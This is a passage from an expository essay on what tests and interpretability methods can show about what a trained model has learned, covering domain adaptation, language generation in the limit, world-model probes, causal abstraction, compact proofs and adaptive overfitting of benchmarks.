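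A second example has covariate shift and a shared solution, but the source and target inputs are not similar. The source is again the odd numbers, now labelled yes up to 970, no from 971 to 990, and yes above 990. The target is the even numbers above 990. A rule that always gives yes is right on 98% of the source, and a rule that gives yes only up to 970 is right on 99%. The first rule is perfect on the target if the labels there are all yes, and the second is perfect if they are all no. A good shared solution exists in both cases, but the learner can't determine which rule it is.

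A common remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. In the second example, this means giving more weight to 991, 993 and so on, which are labelled yes. If the target labels are also yes, re-weighting is right on every target input, while ordinary training, which picks the more accurate cut-off at 970, is wrong on all of them. If the target labels are no, the results are reversed. Ben-David and colleagues give a similar pair of cases and conclude that re-weighting is unreliable when the only information about the target comes from unlabelled inputs.

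Extending addition from three digits to five has the same form as the second example. The correct sum for a given input doesn't depend on the distribution, so covariate shift holds exactly, and if the network can represent the carrying rule, a shared solution also exists. But five-digit inputs are very different from three-digit ones. A model may still extrapolate correctly, but something else, such as its inductive bias, would have to explain why.

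These theorems are about learners that have no labels from the target. If the learner knew that all the target labels were the same, one labelled even number would settle either example. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that guarantees for transfer contain the source error, the distance between the input distributions, and a term for how hard the particular transfer is. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the distance, but estimating the last term usually requires some labels from the target. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which plenty of unlabelled inputs make up for having few labelled source examples. They also prove that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

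### What the test loss leaves open

For language models, a version of this problem remains even with unlimited data. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of the most useful abilities of language models don't follow from a low test loss. It describes this in terms of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence narrows the candidate answers to one.

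Researchers trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules together define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A model given the beginning abaa, which already breaks the second rule, could still obey the first by adding two b's to make abaabb. A different model might count only the a's before the first b. For that model, the opening ab is already complete, so it might stop at abaa.

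Both models can complete aa and aab perfectly and have the same test loss. No string in the language begins with abaa, so the loss never depends on what a model does after that prefix. Collecting more strings from the same language would not change this.

The transformer that Reizinger and colleagues trained kept the numbers equal in 43.7% of its completions of such rule-breaking beginnings, while an untrained network almost never did. They also trained two more versions with extra examples, some designed to encourage this behaviour and some to disrupt it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but kept the numbers equal at very different rates. The 43.7% therefore comes from the network's inductive bias. It is good evidence that the transformer had learned something like the first rule, but nobody could have inferred this from the loss.

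A similar argument applies to text that is very rare but not impossible, as most text is. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier theorists proved that, in a simplified world of documents, a model that exactly matches the training distribution can do this once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues proved that an almost exact match isn't enough. For any tolerance, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, there is a model that matches the distribution within that tolerance but whose most likely answer is wrong.

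Suppose that one document in a billion contains a particular kind of prompt, and that the right answer follows it 60% of the time and a wrong answer 40%. Model A matches these probabilities and Model B swaps them, but the two models are identical everywhere else. Model A's preferred answer to these prompts is always right, and Model B's is always wrong. Yet B's average loss per document is only about 0.08 billionths of a nat higher (0.2 × ln 1.5 billionths), which is too small a difference for any realistic test set to reveal.

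Model B is contrived, and the proof constructs a different one for each prompt length. Language models do learn in context, but the theorem means that their low loss doesn't by itself explain why they can.

Two models with the same loss can also respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which two versions of a transformer had the same loss after initial training, but differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning for another task.

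### Producing a language without identifying it

Producing valid sentences is, in a precise sense, much easier than working out which language they belong to, yet people often take fluent output as evidence that a model has learned a language's grammar.

In this theory, a language is a set of strings. A learner knows a list of candidate languages and receives the strings of one of them, one at a time and in any order, with every string eventually appearing. After each string, it names a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right one. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible for many collections of languages. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that one such collection is the languages recognised by finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

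For example, let the strings be the positive whole numbers. Language 1 contains every odd number and 2, Language 2 also contains 4, and each later language adds the next even number. The full language contains every positive whole number. Suppose some learner could identify all of these languages. An opponent lists strings from Language 1 until the learner names it, then adds 4 and lists strings from Language 2 until the learner names that, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the language being listed is the full one, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on it.

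*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) restates the exact condition for identification, which comes from Dana Angluin's work. Each language must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings, and any other candidate that contains the whole set must also contain a string outside that language. The full language has no such set, because any finite set of whole numbers is also contained in one of the numbered languages.

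If the learner only has to produce new valid strings, it can name an odd number that hasn't appeared yet and never be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that for every countable list of candidate languages, some learner eventually produces only new, valid strings. The languages have to be infinite, as *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, or the learner would run out of new strings.

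At each step, the learner selects, from the candidate languages that fit the strings so far, those that lie inside every earlier fitting candidate on the list. It then produces a string from the last one it has selected. Any candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it will eventually conflict with some string. Once all such candidates have been ruled out, the true language is always among those selected, and any selected from later in the list lie inside it. From then on, the learner's strings are valid even if it never settles on the right language.

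A learner that produces only odd numbers is perfectly fluent, but its output doesn't show whether 10 is valid. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generating valid strings requires only staying inside a safe part of the language, while identifying the language requires finding its whole boundary. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a grammar, meaning a rule that separates all valid strings from all invalid ones.

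Training penalises language models for giving real text a low probability, so we can't assume they have learned only a safe part of the language. A model that ignored the even numbers in the full language, for example, would have a very high loss. Gold's learner also never finds out which strings are invalid. If it did, it could identify the language by always naming the first candidate that fitted everything so far, because some string would eventually rule out each wrong candidate listed before the right one. A tester who wants evidence about grammar should therefore ask a model to judge strings it wouldn't produce itself, including invalid ones.

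Later work has mostly made the contrast between the two tasks more gradual. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable. In the example, a learner must output even numbers it hasn't seen to cover the full language, and some of them will be wrong if the true language is one of the numbered ones. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks between generation and identification, ranked by how much of the language the learner must cover. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) relaxes identification by letting the learner name several candidates at once, and works out when identification then becomes possible.

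Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result on generation has other limits. It doesn't bound the number of examples the learner will need. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that this number can grow exponentially, even when the list of candidates is finite and the languages are of standard kinds. For any finite list, though, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that a fixed number of examples is always enough, whichever language is the true one and whatever the order of the strings, even with noisy data, prompts or feedback. The theorem also doesn't extend to every uncountable collection. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives two collections that each allow generation, but whose union does not.

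### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, tried to measure the difference in trained models. They studied tasks that a finite automaton can describe, such as following streets or playing a board game. The usual test checks whether a model's next move is legal, but a model can pass it without tracking anything. For example, if a board has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and any column is a legal move until it is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

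"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model recognises the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as north or east, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each list began with the origin and destination. One transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the taxis' pick-up and drop-off points, and another on 91 million random walks through the same streets. The experiment then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

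| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Compression score (perfect is 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of distinguishing continuations recognised | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |

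The shortest-route model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of points. But when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of its routes failed. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, and about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets pointing in impossible directions and some that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the first map's flaws.

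The failures on detours are easy to explain, since shortest routes contain no detours and many different maps would fit them equally well. The model trained on random walks, which were far more varied, handled detours almost perfectly. But it scored only 0.50 on compression, so the stricter tests can also detect inconsistencies that have little effect on a model's behaviour in practice. The pattern was similar for the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed the new tests and couldn't handle unexpected moves, while one trained on artificial games did well at both.

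### Planets, ellipses and forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts the orbits of planets has learned Newton's laws. Its method, called an inductive bias probe, is to give a trained model small amounts of data on a new task and see how it extrapolates. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat planets with the same positions, velocities and masses the same way.

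A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions in new ones with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But after fine-tuning on 100 small artificial datasets based on the Newtonian quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and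 masses.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to draw the current board, the drawings were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real board. This suggests that the models had recovered about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the planetary result. The 2025 model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens instead of as a number, and nothing in the design indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the model had only partly learned this. They trained new transformers on plain numbers, with a little noise to make the models more stable, and varied how many past positions each could use.

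The internal activations of the model given 100 past positions encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The model given only two past positions encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by forces, so Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

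This is strong evidence that the same kind of data can lead to either structure, depending on a design choice, but weaker evidence that the second model had discovered Newton's law. Two positions give a planet's recent velocity, so the model mainly has to work out how the force changes it. A model that predicts well from two positions can therefore hardly avoid computing the force in some form. The simulated planets also all orbited the same sun, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finally, Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the model's activations, whereas the 2025 study tested whether a model could use it in a new task.

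The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately because it could average out noise over many positions. A test of prediction would therefore have favoured it over the model with the structure that people hoped to find. The Keplerian model had also learned a real structure rather than merely memorising its data, since planets do move in ellipses. But that structure, unlike the other model's, wouldn't apply to a comet leaving the solar system or to a falling apple.

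### When longer inputs are safe

There are also theorems that do justify extrapolation, and for transformers most of them concern inputs longer than any in training.

If two finite automata with m and n states give the same answers on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings. Suppose we know that a model behaves like an automaton with at most ten states, and we want to check that it computes whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states can compute this, so if the model is right on all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits, counting the empty one, it will be right on every longer string too.

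*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits. If two of them agree on every input up to some length C, they agree on all inputs. So if one such transformer computes the correct rule and a trained one matches it on every input up to length C, the trained one has learned that rule exactly. The last step of the usual argument depends on a premise of this sort.

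Checking the premise directly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs. The same work therefore also derives statistical guarantees from samples. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) examines how long the training inputs must be for idealised transformers with one or two layers to generalise to longer inputs, and accepts approximate rather than exact agreement. For one layer, the required length grows with the size of the weights, the vocabulary size, how far back the model's position-based rules reach, and the accuracy required.

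These guarantees do not cover some rules. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) considers an idealised learner that looks for a simple transformer that fits all inputs up to some training length. For rules in a certain class, the learner eventually gets longer inputs right, even if the training length grows much more slowly than the length of the test inputs. The training length can grow in a way that makes the learner fail at infinitely many lengths if the rule is outside that class.

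None of these results describes how gradient descent behaves on a limited sample. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that this makes the negative results more worrying, because a rule that is hard to extend under ideal conditions should be even harder to extend in practice. It also reports growing evidence that model size and the number of examples often don't determine whether a transformer can handle longer inputs. The guarantees also don't cover Lee and colleagues' small addition models, which were trained on only a sample of short sums.

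## Whether inspecting a model's internals settles what it learned

The proof that testers can't rule out a hidden block of failures applies only to testers who see just a model's answers. If the flawed 64-bit adder were an ordinary program, a programmer reading it would soon notice the two comparisons that cause its fault. A trained network is much harder to read, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers and nothing marks which ones handle carries.

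Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover human-readable algorithms from a network's internals. It is the most direct way to support a claim about the mechanism a model uses, and a known mechanism is also a good reason to expect correct answers on untested inputs. But many of its methods fit a second function to the network, and that function can memorise or overfit too.

### What a probe has learned

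Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from these activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe that succeeds on new sentences may have learned parts of speech by itself, so its success does not establish that the network represents them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that as long as the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data could learn any task from them.

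To check for this, they invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

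| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units could have got most of its score by memorising. Accuracy on random tags in effect measures the probe's capacity, much as the random-label experiments did for image networks. Unlike in those experiments, Hewitt and Liang scored the probes on new sentences, where memorising still helps because most of the words also appeared in training. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

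Selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags even though other evidence suggested it added little of its own, and questions whether random tags rule out help from the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to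 describe the labels given the activations, so whatever the probe memorises adds to the count.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers now design them to test for the particular shortcut that worries them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored about 0.28 higher on average than the control probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama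 model, and about 0.26 higher on a slightly smaller Qwen model.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. A network could clearly encode the carry and never use it. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes to find out if the network uses the carry.

### Swapping parts of a computation

Causal abstraction is the leading way of doing this. Suppose we hypothesise that a network adds two-digit numbers by working out a carry. The carry is 1 for 38 + 45, which gives 83, and 0 for 21 + 14. If we run the carrying algorithm on 38 + 45 but replace its carry with the 0 from 21 + 14, it returns 73. To test the network, we take the activations that supposedly hold the carry from its run on 21 + 14, substitute them into its run on 38 + 45, and check whether it also answers 73. The share of such swaps in which the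 network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If they agree on every possible swap, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

Usually no single neuron represents the carry, so researchers also need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which represent the carry. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that as many swaps as possible produce the predicted output.

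Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as we like. For any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions, some map makes every swap agree. The conditions are:

- Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
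- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because a complicated enough map can be a lookup table. If we can list the inputs, we can also list the swaps between them. For each swap, the map only has to lead to activations that produce the algorithm's answer, and the conditions guarantee that such activations exist. The map then carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection decades earlier to simple theories of when a physical system performs a computation.

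In experiments, flexible maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't show. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items are of the same kind, either both matching or both mismatched. In the best of five runs with the most flexible map, a small network with random parameters agreed with an algorithm for this task on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

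The researchers then studied Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Anna". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet flexible maps gave nearly perfect agreement for untrained models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but agreement was nearly perfect from the start.

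These maps generalised to new sentences, so they weren't just tables of the training swaps. But agreement was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data.

### What restricting the maps assumes

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and agrees that, in a minimal sense, these networks implement every such algorithm. But it argues that most of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in unobserved cases. If we think a child who solves puzzles about matching shapes and faces is using a general notion of sameness, we should expect her to match arrows too. By this standard, a map that fails on new names does not provide a useful explanation.

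One way to rule out such maps is to allow only linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations. The test is then informative again because it can fail. Sutter and colleagues found that agreement under linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the Pythia model's ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also cites a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered questions, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

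The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks encode the variables we care about linearly. They often seem to, but evidence of exceptions is growing, and a linear map could miss a variable that is encoded nonlinearly. If we allow more complicated maps to catch such variables, we need a principled limit on the maps' complexity, and Sutter and colleagues argue that nobody has one.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead, by joining two unrelated parts of a network and making them look like one mechanism. Suppose a language model's activations include a number *g*, which is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and a number *s*, which makes the model write "are" when positive and "is" when negative. The model never uses *g* to choose the verb, and *s* is −1 for every singular subject.

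Suppose a model's state encodes gender as *g* (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and number as *s* (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). A linear map can describe the same state by *g* and *s* − *g*, which are −1 and 0 for a sentence about one man. If we replace the −1 with the 1 from a sentence about a woman and convert back, *s* becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the model writes "are". The swap appears to show that the model uses plural verbs for women. Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B and proved that it can happen with any two such directions if the activations are well enough separated.

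Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier researchers had failed to find the carry in its activations using maps that only rotate them. Sutter and colleagues added one small step, a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps then changed the tens digit much as the carrying algorithm predicts.

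When they deleted those two dimensions, however, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10. Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so these results don't prove that the model ignores those dimensions, but they give good reason to doubt that the model uses them to represent the carry. The results also fit the evidence that a closely related Llama model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, in which case there may be no single carry signal to find.

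### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one mechanistic explanation would pass the usual tests if a network were small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether either the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't.

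They searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85, each of which could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from the algorithms, they tried only two, and both passed every swap test, in 159 different placements.

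Larger networks made this worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. The circuit counts are too low, because the search in these larger experiments skipped the densest circuits.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a model carries digits. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so an explanation has to hold in only four cases. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But two different algorithms did pass the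 tests perfectly in the same network, which is a real problem for claims about mechanism.

The ambiguity doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the circuits may be different samples of one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that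 features, the directions in activation space that researchers use to describe a network, don't form a unique decomposition either.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets us do so is enough. This is a sensible reply, but it gives up the claim about mechanism. Someone who says that a model adds by carrying is making a claim about how it computes the sum, as well as about its behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because in these experiments that criterion didn't narrow the explanations to one.

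### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping round to 0 at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so they could train on 30% of them and test the model on all the others. The model became almost perfect on those, which left only the question of how it computed the answers.

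They concluded that it uses this method:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *ka*/113 of a full turn.
2. It uses trigonometric identities to find the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. For each possible answer, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
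4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would hardly be enough to identify the right answer. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores easily rules it out.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. A formula built from the five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in the model's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions that carry those frequencies into the output, the model's loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the model did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The supposed carry in Llama failed this kind of check, because the model could add almost as well without it.

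The work also revealed a gradual change that test scores had missed. The model had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it kept failing on new ones until about pass 9,400. Its training and test losses were nearly flat between those points. During that time, deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its performance on the training pairs, because the model was gradually switching to the rotation method. However, this measure couldn't have served as an early warning, because it relies on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished model.

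Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task. Networks can also learn other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how earlier researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains more about how the frequencies emerge during training, but still for two-layer networks. A full-sized language model may use yet another method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

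### Turning an explanation into a proof

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove something about its answers without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters. The task was to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs.

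These models work in a simple way. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the attention, and then they copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this account to write proofs of different lengths, where length means the computation needed to check the proof:

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Operations |
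|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its parts and check those | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Also use the account of how attention works | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The 95% proof is about four million times shorter than one that tries every input. Attention takes a weighted average, so if no smaller number can overturn the right answer by itself, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

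Such a proof covers every input and, unlike a random test, has no chance of error. But testing a few thousand random inputs would give a tighter estimate of average accuracy, with only a small risk of being wrong. The 95% proof also allows for failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it can't establish that a model has learned the rule exactly. In this experiment, only trying every input could show how often a model fails, and that was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

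The shorter proofs are weaker because each part of the model does a little more than the explanation covers, and the proof has to allow for these leftovers combining in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly don't. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the real error stayed small, but the worst-case error became so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind will be harder to write for deeper networks, where errors can combine in more places.

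The proofs are also relevant to the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation generally gave stronger bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. This test may not single out one explanation, but it is much stricter than agreement under swaps, because the bound must hold for the model's actual parameters whatever the explanation claims.

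By mid-2026, researchers had extended the method to modular addition and related operations from group theory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activations with a small number of features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses automatic verification software to find circuits with guarantees that hold over whole ranges of inputs. It tests this on standard benchmarks from an annual verification competition, and describes such software as improving quickly but still of limited use for state-of-the-art models.

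## Where the theory has shaped evaluation practice and where it has not

Most people who evaluate AI models run benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a standard way of scoring the answers, rather than writing proofs about the models or tracing their mechanisms. Guarantees for held-out tests require the model to be independent of the test questions. Developers often break this independence by repeatedly using the same benchmark to choose between models or by training a model on its questions. Theorists warned about repeated testing in particular, but so far it has mostly done little harm, and training on the questions can do far more.

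### How a test wears out

Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes/no labels set by coin tosses, so nobody can expect to do better than 50%. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder* how a contestant could still climb the leaderboard. She submits 1,000 random lists of answers and keeps the 500 or so that score at least 50%. On average, these lists are right on about 50.6% of the labels. A majority vote among them produces a combined list that scores about 61%, although it would be right only half the time on new labels.

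If she had fixed all 1,000 lists in advance and picked the best, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would limit the inflation to about 3.6 points, with 95% confidence. Further inflation comes from using earlier scores to decide what to submit next, which is called adaptivity. For k submissions and n labels, the possible error grows as √(k/n) with adaptivity and only as √((log k)/n) without it.

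An honest analyst can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes that were unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute against the held-out data, which seemed a sensible precaution, made the held-out score unreliable.

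### Two ways to protect a test

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. It works like this:

1. The analyst asks how accurate a model is, and the program computes its accuracy on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the program returns the training figure.
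3. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data unless a model has overfitted its training data. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions that is exponential in the number of held-out examples, as long as few of them use up the budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

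The Ladder, which is even simpler, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A list of when those improvements happened and how big they were would contain everything the leaderboard has revealed. So few lists are possible that a union bound can cover every model a contestant could have submitted. The argument is close to the one behind the Occam bound, but here the short description is of what the contestant has learned from the test.

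Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, because the contestants had hardly overfitted. Kaggle's cruder protection was to limit how often contestants could submit, show them their scores on one part of the test set, and decide the winner on another part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the same division into public and private leaderboards.

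### New test sets for old benchmarks

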